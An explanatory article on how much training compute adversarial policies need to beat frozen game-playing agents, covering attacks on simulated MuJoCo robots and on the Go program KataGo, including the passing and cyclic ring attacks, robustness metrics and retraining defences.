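# How much compute it takes to beat a superhuman game AI with a specialised attacker

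## How an attacker's training cost is compared with its victim's

An adversarial policy is a game-playing agent that researchers train to beat one particular opponent. The opponent, called the victim, has finished training and no longer changes how it plays. The adversary makes only legal moves, tends to win by luring the victim into blunders, and may lose to almost any other player. Researchers have built such adversaries against simulated robots, StarCraft agents and Go programs stronger than any human, and in most cases training the adversary took far less compute than training the victim. The size of the difference depends on which computation one counts and what one considers an attack.

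Most of the evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory. The usual victim is KataGo, a free program whose code and trained networks anyone can download.

### How the victims learn to play

KataGo learns from games against itself or its earlier versions, which is called self-play. It follows the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017). The method uses a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a policy **p**, a probability for each possible move, and a value *v*, an estimate of how the game will end (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss).

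The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Wu (2019), KataGo's developer, gives the rule in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Starting from the current position, the search walks down the tree, and at each step it takes the move *c* with the largest

V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value found so far below that move, P(c) is the network's probability for it, N(c) is the number of times the search has already taken it, N is the total of these counts over all available moves, and k is a constant. The first term favours moves with a high average value so far. The second favours moves that the network rates as probable and the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the program adds it and has the network evaluate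 it. The number of visits is the number of positions examined in this way before the program makes a move. With one visit, the program does no search and plays straight from the policy.

Training closes the loop. Each finished game yields a result *z*, and each search yields a distribution **π** over moves, according to how often the search tried them. The program then adjusts the network to shrink

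(z − v)² − **π** · log **p**

plus a small penalty on large weights. In other words, the network learns to guess at a glance what the search took hundreds of visits to find out, which makes the next round of searches better, and so on. Nearly all the expense lies in playing the games. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate AlphaZero's games and only 64, of a newer generation, to train the network on them.

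An agent that trains only against itself gets little practice in positions it would never bring about. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) name this as a likely cause of KataGo's weaknesses, though they have not proved it.

### A frozen opponent leaves a one-player game

In self-play the opponent improves whenever the learner does, so the target keeps moving. An attacker whose victim has stopped learning has an easier job. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), who introduced this kind of attack in *Adversarial Policies*, write the point out formally. A two-player game has a transition function T(s, a_α, a_ν), which gives the chances of each next state when the adversary does a_α and the victim does a_ν in state s. If the victim's policy π_ν never changes, the attacker can fold it into the rules of the game:

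T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(· | s)

Treating the victim as part of the environment leaves a one-player game, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns by trial and reward) can train the attacker. The rules of the game alone don't determine T_α, because it also depends on the victim's replies, which the attacker has to learn by playing.

An attacker may also need a smaller network than its victim. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a paper on Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, argues that a compact network is enough for an exploiter because its opponent doesn't change while the exploiter trains. The paper also reports that Solly became harder to exploit the longer it had trained.

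In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to KataGo and called it victim-play. The adversary plays repeatedly against the frozen victim, and the researchers keep training data only from the adversary's own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40. It starts from random weights and would learn very little by losing every game to a superhuman player, so the researchers used a curriculum. They began with early, weak versions of KataGo, moved on to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose, and then increased the victim's search. This worked because KataGo's whole training history is public. Someone attacking a closed commercial program might have only the final version to practise on.

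Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Attacking a victim that kept updating during the attack would be a different problem, and Tseng and colleagues list such updating as a possible defence.

The attacker's access to the victim also matters. Gleave and colleagues assume black-box access, in which the attacker sees only the victim's moves but can request as many as it likes. With gray-box access, which both Go papers assume, the attacker can also run the victim's network on any position, without seeing the weights. During search, an ordinary program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but the adversary in these papers samples them from the victim's network. This model of the victim is imperfect because it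 leaves out the victim's own search, but it is much better than assuming that KataGo plays like the adversary. White-box access includes the weights. KataGo's weights are free to download, so the researchers chose to limit themselves to gray-box access.

### From how badly to how cheaply

In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much it loses, relative to perfect play, against the opponent best suited to beat it. Nobody can compute this exactly for a game the size of Go, so researchers estimate it by training an opponent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the common procedure of freezing the policy, training an exploiter against it until the exploiter stops improving, and reporting the exploiter's success rate.

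For a game like chess or Go, exploitability, which measures how badly a player does against its worst opponent, leaves out most of what one wants to know. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable because both lose every game to their worst opponent, yet the first is obviously the better player. They suggest looking at how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by how much training it takes.

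The simplest comparison is the compute ratio, which is the adversary's training compute divided by the victim's. Wang and colleagues put this ratio at about 14% for the best-known attack on KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues turned the idea into a definition, which they call training-compute robustness. Take a policy π that spends a fixed amount of compute I on each move. Its robustness at level p is

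R_p(π) = the least compute that any training scheme needs to produce an adversary which beats π in at least a share (1 − p) of games, while spending no more than I per move

The level p is the largest share of games that the victim may still win. An adversary that wins 97% of its games is therefore evidence about R_p at the 3% level, and one that wins half is evidence about the 50% level. Lower levels are harder to reach, so R_p rises or stays the same as p falls. Dividing R_p by the compute used to train π gives the relative version, which has no units and doesn't depend on the type of chip.

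The definition limits compute per move because an attacker could otherwise win by searching longer, which would not reveal a weakness in the victim. The published attacks do not always stay within this limit. Wang and colleagues' adversary searches 600 positions per move and calls KataGo's large network as it does so, so it uses far more compute per move than a KataGo that plays without search. It uses less than a KataGo with 4,096 visits, so those results fit the definition.

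### Why experiments only give upper bounds

R_p is a minimum over every possible training scheme, including algorithms and settings nobody has thought of, so no laboratory can search them all. An experiment tries one scheme, and if the adversary wins often enough, the compute used to train it gives an upper bound on R_p. A published ratio of 14% therefore means 14% or less, since another scheme may need less compute.

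A failed attack does not give a lower bound on the compute needed to beat the victim. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against their own copy of AlphaZero in chess. They could exploit the version saved after 50,000 training steps but none of the versions saved after 100,000 or more. The later versions were not necessarily more robust. Timbers and colleagues' explanation was that the exploiter never won a first game, so it had no wins to learn from. They thought a better starting network might fix this.

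At the 50% level, R_p can be bounded without an experiment. It is never more than the compute used to train the victim, because an attacker can always repeat that training and win half the games against its equal. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the relative figure at this level is always below 1, though strictly the argument shows only that it is at most 1. The bound doesn't hold at stricter levels, such as 90%, because repeating the victim's training produces a player that wins only half the games. If the victim played perfectly and took each colour equally often, no adversary could win more than half, however much compute it used.

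With white-box access, the training compute needed to reach a 50% win rate is zero, because the attacker can copy the victim's weights. This is true however strong the victim is, so the figure is useless for comparing victims. It is also a reason to keep to the gray-box rule even when the weights are public. Wang and colleagues started their adversary from random weights because their rules forbade copying, and because they expected a random start to turn up weaknesses, whereas a copy would just become a stronger Go player.

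### Why a cheap win is not yet an exploit

Someone who beats a famous Go program using 2% of the compute it took to train may have found a weakness in it, or may just be better at training Go programs.

An attacker can need less training compute than its victim because its training was more efficient, as happened when KataGo beat ELF OpenGo. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, took about 74 GPU-years to train. Wu trained KataGo for 19 days on about 27 chips, or 1.4 GPU-years, and it then won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo. Both sides searched 1,600 positions per move, and their final networks had the same nominal size. Taken literally, the definition puts ELF OpenGo's relative robustness at the 50% level at no more than about 2%, which is lower than the figure for the best-known attack on KataGo. KataGo achieved this by playing better Go, without using a trick to beat ELF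 OpenGo.

Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call such a result an attack, and they ask for non-transitivity as further evidence. Results are non-transitive when A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. An adversary that wins because it has become a stronger player should also beat the people its victim beats, while one that exploits a particular flaw should lose to them.

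Wang and colleagues' adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses badly to novices. One of the paper's authors, a novice at Go, played the strongest version twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public Go server, the adversary played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. During those games its search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than a human's, which must have handicapped it somewhat. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have changed much, and given the margins that seems right.

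The Go result is convincing because KataGo is much stronger than the players who can beat the adversary. A small cycle among three strong programs would prove little, since evenly matched players often have styles that counter one another.

That distance was also unexpected on theoretical grounds. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved that Go contains cycles of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each beating the one before and the first beating the last. But they expected these cycles among mediocre strategies, the wide middle of the spinning top, and few near the tip, where the strongest players are. In one version of their model, strategies fall into layers, and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one, so members of a cycle must share a layer. If the adversary, KataGo and a novice form a cycle, all three belong to the same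 layer, and a layer that holds both a beginner and a superhuman program is not a useful measure of skill. The model may still describe players who are trying to play well, but it gives little assurance that a strong player will beat an opponent trained for something else.

### Units

Papers measure training in three main units. Work on simulated robots counts timesteps, which are single steps of the simulation. The Go papers mostly use V100 GPU-days, the work one Nvidia V100 chip does in a day, and convert time on other chips to that unit. Some Go figures count games instead.

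Comparing timesteps or games can give a different result from comparing compute, because a timestep or a game takes more compute when the networks are larger or when either player searches more positions per move. Wang and colleagues' adversary used 14% of KataGo's training compute but played less than 2% as many games, because late in its training it was playing a KataGo that searched up to 131,072 positions before every move.

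## Attacks on simulated robots

Researchers first reported training budgets for both adversary and victim in attacks on simulated robots. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversaries less than 3% as much training as their victims had, and in two of the four games the adversaries won without ever standing up.

### Four games and a small budget

The games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robotics research. Trapit Bansal and colleagues designed them and in 2018 released the trained agents that became the victims. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins by staying on its feet until the other falls. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each agent senses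 the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints.

The victims learned by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps. The adversaries trained for 20 million timesteps, which is 1.5% of the total for the longest-trained victims and 2.9% for the shortest-trained. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. These figures cover one training run each and exclude the repeated runs and the search for good settings.

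Timesteps are probably a fair proxy for compute here. None of these agents searches before it acts, and their networks are tiny, with feed-forward layers of 64 units. A timestep of adversary training should therefore take about as much compute as a timestep of self-play, unlike in Go.

Gleave and colleagues trained the adversaries with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After each batch of games, PPO adjusts the policy to increase the average of

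min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here the advantage, A, is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that situation, and ρ is the new policy's probability for the action divided by the old policy's. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a good action by more than 20% in one update does not increase the objective any further, which keeps learning stable. The adversary received a reward only when the game ended, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Bansal's group had also given the victims frequent intermediate rewards early in training.

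### Winning from the floor

In You Shall Not Pass, the best adversary won 86% of its games, while the ordinary blocker among the released agents won 47%. The adversary collapses into a contorted heap, and the runner, which could run past it, falls over without being touched. The adversaries in Kick and Defend also stay on the ground, and they beat most of the kickers more often than the ordinary goalkeepers did.

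In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. The first of its three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% of games against the second victim and 45% against the third, but in both cases the best of the ordinary opponents won more often. Against these two victims, 20 million timesteps of training therefore produced a fairly good opponent rather than an exploit.

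In You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, the adversary's particular movements matter, because the victims rarely lose to an opponent just because it is unfamiliar. Gleave and colleagues tested this by having the victims play one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. Each won less than 1% of games. In Kick and Defend, however, these two opponents won 30% to 50% of games.

### Blinding the victim

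Wang and colleagues could point to their Go adversary's losses to novices as evidence that it was not simply the better player. Gleave and colleagues had no human novices, so they changed the victim instead. Their "masked" victim used the same network, but its input for the adversary's position was fixed at a value typical of an opponent's starting position. It still received information about its own body, but not about what the opponent was doing.

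Against the ordinary blocker, a blind runner does worse, as expected, and the blocker's win rate rises from 47% to 78%. Against the adversary, a blind runner does much better, winning 99% of its games, while a runner that can see loses 86%. This suggests that the adversary wins only through what the runner sees, since an adversary that was good at blocking would have found a blind runner easier to stop.

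Gleave and colleagues describe the result as non-transitive. Which of the two versions of the victim does better depends on the blocker, so they can't be ranked on a single scale of skill, where the better runner would do better against everyone. This isn't quite a rock-paper-scissors cycle, because both versions are runners and never play each other.

They also fitted a statistical model to the activations that a normal opponent produces in the victim's network, then measured how probable the activations were during other games. Games against the adversary produced the least probable activations. Those from games against a randomly moving opponent were only slightly more probable, but random blockers almost never win. Unusual activations may therefore be necessary for the exploit, but they can't fully explain it.

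*Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) repeated the masking test with its own adversaries. Blinding the victim raised its share of games won or drawn from 26% to 98% in You Shall Not Pass and from 14% to 94% in Kick and Defend, but only from 53% to 67% in Sumo Humans. Presumably a low, stable stance is hard to topple whether or not the other wrestler can see it, so part of what the sumo adversaries learned is ordinary wrestling skill.

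In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) removed the victim's position from the adversary's input. In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1% because it could no longer see the runner it had to stop. The win rate of an adversary trained by Gleave and colleagues' method fell only from 56% to 48%. This adversary hardly needs to know what the runner is doing, so its exploit must be close to a fixed routine, which may be one reason it takes little compute to learn. The result was again different in Sumo, where the same method's adversary won 22% of games when it could see the victim's position and none when it could not.

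If the attack works through the victim's observations, it should work better when the adversary controls more of them. Gleave and colleagues tested this by comparing the two sumo games. A humanoid's joint positions take up 24 numbers in the opponent's input and an ant's take up only 15, and the adversaries did much worse as ants. This result fits the hypothesis, but the two bodies also differ in other ways. Four legs are steadier than two, so an ant may be harder to confuse into falling over.

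### Later attacks on the same robots

Later papers kept these victims and changed how the adversary learns, mostly in pursuit of higher win rates rather than lower costs.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to measuring the compute an attack needs. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.) They added a term to the PPO objective that rewards the adversary for changing the victim's next action a lot while changing the victim's observation only a little. The term's weight varies from moment to moment with an estimate of how strongly the victim's network is responding to the adversary. To compute the term and its weight, the attacker trains a copy of the victim's network on recordings of what the victim observes and does. This requires more access than Gleave and colleagues gave their attacker. Using the victim's real network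 instead of the copy made little difference.

On You Shall Not Pass, the method averaged a win rate of about 60% over eight runs of 20 million timesteps, while Gleave and colleagues' older method averaged about 50%. The newer method reached 50% after about 11 million timesteps, which is between 0.8% and 1.6% of the timesteps used to train the victims. The older method needed all 20 million.

The older method's 50% is far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues published for the same game. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of initial states, to which reinforcement learning is known to be sensitive. They do not mention a simpler contributor, which is that the 86% comes from the best of five runs and the 50% is an average. Both numbers are legitimate, since an attacker can keep the best adversary and discard the failed runs, but the compute spent on those runs has to be counted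 too.

Guo and colleagues started from the observation that in many games one player's gain is not exactly the other's loss. Their adversary maximises

V_α − V_ν

where V_α is its own expected reward and V_ν the victim's. In a strictly zero-sum game this amounts to the same thing as Gleave and colleagues' objective, as they acknowledge. The sumo games are not zero-sum, because a draw costs both players 1,000 points, as much as a loss. An adversary that looks only at its own reward therefore has no reason to prefer a draw to a defeat. For one that maximises the difference, a win is worth 2,000, a draw 0 and a defeat −2,000 (leaving aside smaller rewards during play), so a draw is well worth having.

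In Sumo Ants, the adversary learned to force a draw. The rules declare a draw if a player falls out of the arena without having touched its opponent, so the adversary jumped off. It avoided defeat in about 88% of games. Masking the victim made no difference, because the trick does not depend on what the victim sees. The adversary exploited a loophole in the rules, so the result provides little evidence about the victim's robustness.

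In the other three games, the method won more often than Gleave and colleagues' did. Its average win rate peaked at 80% in Kick and Defend, 73% in You Shall Not Pass and 51% in Sumo Humans, compared with 70%, 51% and 36% for the older method. Guo and colleagues had chosen the victims most resistant to the older attack. They trained their attackers for 35 million timesteps, or 2.6% to 5.1% of the victims' training, but each timestep took more computation than in the older method because the new one also learns to predict the victim's reward. On the same machine, a full run took 20 hours instead of 16 in You Shall Not Pass and 32 instead of 23 in Kick and Defend.

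Bui and colleagues also trained for 35 million timesteps, on one graphics card. They added an imitator, a second network that learns to copy the victim while the adversary is training. At every step, it predicts the victim's next action and passes the prediction to the adversary. In the stronger version, the imitator is also trained towards actions that would hurt the adversary, so it predicts the actions of a slightly better player than the victim. The adversary still plays against the unchanged victim. They tested each method over 1,000 games. The table gives the percentage of games the opponent won. For the sumo games, the figures in brackets count wins and draws together.

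| Game | Ordinary opponent | Method of Gleave and colleagues | Method of Guo and colleagues | Bui and colleagues, stronger imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 | 48 | 80 | 89 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 56 | 68 | 67 |
| Sumo Humans | 7 (7) | 22 (61) | 36 (77) | 72 (87) |
| Sumo Ants | 39 (56) | 10 (41) | 2 (81) | 3 (80) |

The imitator doubles the previous best result in Sumo Humans but brings no improvement in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, every adversary wins less often than the ordinary opponent.

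These numbers do not match the original ones well. The ordinary blocker wins 38% of games here and 47% in Gleave and colleagues' tests, even though only one runner and one blocker were released for that game. A nine-point gap over 1,000 games is too large to be chance, so the set-ups must differ somewhere. In Sumo Humans, one known difference is how a game is scored when a wrestler falls before anyone has touched it. Under the original rules this is a draw. Gleave and colleagues changed it to a loss so that attacks without contact could count, but the later papers kept the draw. This probably explains much of why the same method wins only 22% of games but avoids defeat in 61%.

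### Retraining the victim

Gleave and colleagues tested the obvious defence, training the victim against the adversary, in You Shall Not Pass. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%, but the retrained runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. A second runner, trained against both, kept most of its skill against the ordinary blocker, which won 57% of games, up from 48%.

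Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries from scratch against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, and they beat the original runner too. The first adversary made the runner fall without touching it, while the new ones lie where the runner will trip over them. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining had closed off the attacks that work purely by confusion, which is an optimistic reading of one round in one game. Retraining gave the defender no advantage in compute, because both sides used the same training procedure and the attacker could overcome the defence with about as much compute as the defence had taken.

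Later work solved the problem of forgetting but not the problem of the second attack. Wu and colleagues' retrained runner won more than 95% of games against their adversary but only 16.3% against an ordinary blocker. They suspected that the retraining games lacked variety. Guo and colleagues then retrained a runner on an equal mix of adversarial and ordinary games. It won 93% of games against the adversary and scored 59% against an ordinary opponent, down from 60% before retraining.

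Retraining an agent against one attack protects it poorly against others, at least in Kick and Defend. Three retrained kickers each played Bui and colleagues' adversary. The kicker retrained on that adversary won 91% of games, the one retrained on Guo and colleagues' adversary won 52%, and the one retrained on Gleave and colleagues' won 31%. Even the 91% came from an easy test, because the adversary had trained against the original kicker and could not adapt to the retrained one.

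Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, a paper on defences, make this objection to retraining in general: whoever retrains against one adversary invites the attacker to train another. Nor does repeating the exercise necessarily help. They show that alternating rounds of attack and retraining can fail to settle down even in simple two-player games. Their alternative is to train both players towards a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies (π₁*, π₂*) from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a zero-sum game, such a pair satisfies

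V₁(π₁, π₂*) ≤ V₁(π₁*, π₂*) ≤ V₁(π₁*, π₂)

for every alternative π₁ and π₂, where V₁ is the first player's expected reward. The right-hand inequality is the useful one for a defender, because it means that no opponent, however it was trained, can push the first player below its equilibrium value. They prove that their training method converges to such a point. The proof concerns the limit of training, and a run that stops after a finite number of steps may still leave something for an attacker to find.

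### How good the victims were

The masked-victim test works on simulated robots because a runner can still run with a frozen view of its opponent. Go has no equivalent test, since KataGo can't play the game without seeing its opponent's stones. The robot test is therefore the most direct evidence that an adversary trained with little compute wins by misleading its victim rather than by playing well.

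The victims, however, were not very good. In Kick and Defend, a goalkeeper that stood still or moved at random won 30% to 50% of the time, so the kickers often failed to score against no real defence. Gleave and colleagues never measured the victims against people, and a fair match would be hard to arrange because no person can steer a humanoid joint by joint. But anybody who can walk can get past a blocker lying on the floor, so the runner was far below human level at the skill the attack exposed.

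A ratio of 1.5% to 2.9% has two possible explanations. Self-play may leave weaknesses that take little compute to find, however long it runs, or these agents may have had weaknesses that more training would have removed. The robot experiments can't show which explanation is right, because every victim trained for between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps, and none of these papers reports attacks on the same agent at widely different stages of its training to test whether the attacker needs more compute as the victim trains longer.

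## Attacks on Go programs that had no special defence

KataGo is a much stronger victim than any of the robots. Even without search, the network that Wang and colleagues attacked plays at about the level of a weak professional. They estimate that it overtakes the best human players at around 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its rating is more than 600 points above that of the top-ranked professional, which implies winning about 97 games in 100. These estimates link results from games between many programs and people, so they rely on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary opponents but fails for adversaries.

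The figure for KataGo's training compute is also an estimate. Its developers recorded 6,730 V100 GPU-days for the training on their own hardware, but nobody logged the compute for the rest, which ran on volunteers' machines. Wang and colleagues scaled the recorded figure in proportion to the training data, which had grown about 2.4 times by the end, to get 15,881 GPU-days. They regard this as a minimum because the later games used larger networks and more search. If it is, their ratios of attacker compute to KataGo's training compute are slightly too high. A later estimate lowers the best-known ratio from 14% to about 10%.

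### Liberties, passing and scoring

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes its stones. Stones never move once placed, so a surrounded group survives only by connecting to a safe group, capturing some of the surrounding stones, or enclosing two separate empty points that the opponent cannot fill at the same time.

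A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in succession. Under area scoring, each player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surround. In these experiments, White also received 6.5 points as compensation for moving second.

When people play Go, they rarely capture every stone that can't escape. After both players pass, they agree on which stones are dead in this way and remove them before counting. Programs can't negotiate like this, so computer Go often uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count the board as it stands. A single dead black stone in a large white area can then deprive White of all the empty points around it, because those points touch both colours. White has to capture the stone before the game ends to get the points.

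The experiments used a slightly more lenient version of these rules. It automatically removes enemy stones only if they are surrounded by "pass-alive" groups, which the opponent could not capture even if their owner passed on every remaining turn.

### A search that expects KataGo's mistakes

An ordinary Go search assumes the opponent will reply well, so it rejects any trap that a competent player can see. The attacks that work on KataGo are traps of this kind. To find them, the adversary needs a search that predicts KataGo's likely replies, including the bad ones.

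Wang and colleagues call their search method adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS. At positions where the adversary is to move, it follows almost the same rule as KataGo's own search, using the adversary's network for the probabilities and values. At positions where KataGo is to move, it draws a move at random from KataGo's policy instead of looking for the best reply.

If KataGo's network gives a blunder a probability of 80% in some position, about 80% of the search's visits to that position continue with the blunder, so the moves leading up to it look good for the adversary. The search's averages and visit counts leave out unfinished positions where KataGo is to move, presumably because the adversary's network trains only on the adversary's turns and its evaluations of those positions would be inaccurate.

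A variant called A-MCTS-R also models KataGo's search, by running the full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. This multiplies the compute required by KataGo's number of visits, so the researchers used the variant only in tests.

Evaluating one position with the adversary's 6-block network takes about 0.7 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 33 billion for KataGo's 40-block network. The attack as a whole reduces compute by much less than this 48-fold difference, because the adversary's search also runs KataGo's network repeatedly.

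The adversary can learn even from its early losses because KataGo's training code trains the network to predict more than the winner, such as which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game. In the curriculum, the adversary moved on to the next version of KataGo once it won more than half its games against the current one. The threshold rose to 75% when the victims began to use search.

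### Winning by passing

The first adversary trained with this process took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search.

The adversary secures one corner of the board and scatters stones through the rest, where KataGo surrounds them. A human player would call the scattered stones dead and consider the game hopeless for the adversary. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary scores its corner, but KataGo gets nothing for most of its large area because the scattered stones are still there.

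In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% in every game, and its predicted winning margin averaged about 135 points. When it then passed, it lost by an average of 86 points.

Commenters on the discussion site LessWrong argued at length about whether this was a flaw in KataGo or in the scoring, under a post titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. The critics pointed out that KataGo would have won the published games under any rules people use. In their view, it had learned to pass when a human would, which is what its users want, and the researchers had beaten it on a technicality.

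One of the researchers replied that KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input and had trained under these rules, among others. KataGo's developer told the researchers that rules of this kind made up between a few per cent and 20% of its training data. None of the area-scoring rules KataGo has supported would have given it the win. The researchers had also turned off the options that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents.

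One critic in the thread accepted most of this but argued that training under a rule teaches a network little if the positions where the rule matters rarely come up. KataGo's network had probably seen very few boards like these, and a small amount of search compensates because the program then checks what happens if both players pass. The measurements support this. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo searched 8 positions per move, and the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 or more. Using A-MCTS-R, the adversary won 88% of games when KataGo searched 8 positions per move but only 8% when it searched 16.

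KataGo did make an error, since it misjudged the result under rules it had been given. But the figure of 0.13% is a poor guide to how much compute it takes to beat a superhuman program. KataGo is not superhuman without search, and the attack stops working at far fewer visits than the 128 KataGo needs to become superhuman.

Another reason to be wary of the 20.4 GPU-day figure is that much of this weakness can be exploited without training. Wang and colleagues wrote a script that plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as possible. It won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, and it won every game against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. When such scripts beat the final network, it was usually because of White's 6.5 bonus points, and they almost never won as Black. The trained adversary wins with either colour, often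 by more than 50 points, so the training made an unreliable attack reliable.

### Patching the first hole

To see whether the method could find an attack that did not rely on KataGo passing, the researchers patched KataGo by hand. The patched program may pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against it, which confirms that its attack depended entirely on KataGo passing. None of the scripts did well either.

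The patch made KataGo slightly weaker. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. The patch also introduced a new flaw. Go has a kind of standoff, called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. A program that isn't allowed to pass may have to move there because it has no other move. One experimental adversary, which started from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the patched program, though it lost to the original.

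An adversary that trains against a patched victim may therefore be exploiting the patch, so researchers have to check any result from such training against the unpatched program. The main attack easily passes this check.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary from random weights against the patched KataGo. This took 2,223 GPU-days, which they estimate is 14.0% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when the program used 4,096 visits. Against the original KataGo, it won all 1,000 games without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. It still won most games at millions of visits.

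One game that the paper analyses in detail shows how the attack works. KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits.

1. The adversary opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo already puts its own chance of winning above 90%, and a strong human would agree.
2. On move 20, the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board that looks dead by any normal judgment. Elsewhere it plays near the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo.
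3. KataGo surrounds the small group. Its surrounding stones eventually join up into a ring, with the adversary's stones inside.
4. From move 74, the adversary slowly builds a second wall around the outside of the ring. This takes more than a hundred moves, and KataGo spends many of its turns elsewhere.
5. Move 189 closes the last way out. Until then KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Now it can't avoid losing the ring, and play goes on for another 109 moves without changing the outcome.

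The researchers' Go expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have seen the danger. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring. In the examples on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary usually beats KataGo by more than 100 points. When the trap fails, the adversary loses by even more, because it has given up most of the board to set the trap.

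The attack sometimes fails. In ten lost games that the expert examined, the adversary always produced a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In six of them, KataGo broke through the outer wall or connected the ring to another group. These moves may not have been a response to the threat, since they are also normal ways to finish a won game. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring but didn't, partly because it modelled KataGo as playing without search. That version of KataGo would have left the ring undefended, so the adversary did not treat the capture as urgent.

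The adversary won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, the sizes on which it built rings. The passing attack worked on every board size tested.

### Why a ring confuses KataGo

Wu, KataGo's developer, hypothesises that the network counts the liberties of a ring of stones several times and so judges the ring to be very safe. A network of this type passes information from each point to its neighbours, layer by layer, so it must in effect add up a group's liberties along the chain of stones. In a ring, the information can travel back to where it began, and the network may be unable to detect that it has already counted those liberties. Rings are rare in normal games, so self-play would do little to correct the mistake.

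There is good evidence that the ring shape itself matters. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and broke it by changing one or two stones, while keeping the same groups alive or dead, the same player ahead and the same move best. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the boards with and without the ring very differently. Inside the network, the difference was concentrated in two or three groups of units, most visibly at layer 26. This shows where the error appears but does not test whether double counting causes it.

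Wu already knew that Go programs had trouble judging ring-shaped groups, but nobody knew that an opponent could produce the situation on demand. The researchers knew neither fact when they began training. The training found the attack by searching for wins. Professionals and amateurs who had studied with KataGo since 2019 had apparently not found it.

### Where the compute went

The 14% figure is the compute used to train the finished adversary, but earlier versions from the same training run were already winning against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

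| Adversary's training (V100 GPU-days) | Share of KataGo's training compute | Games won at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

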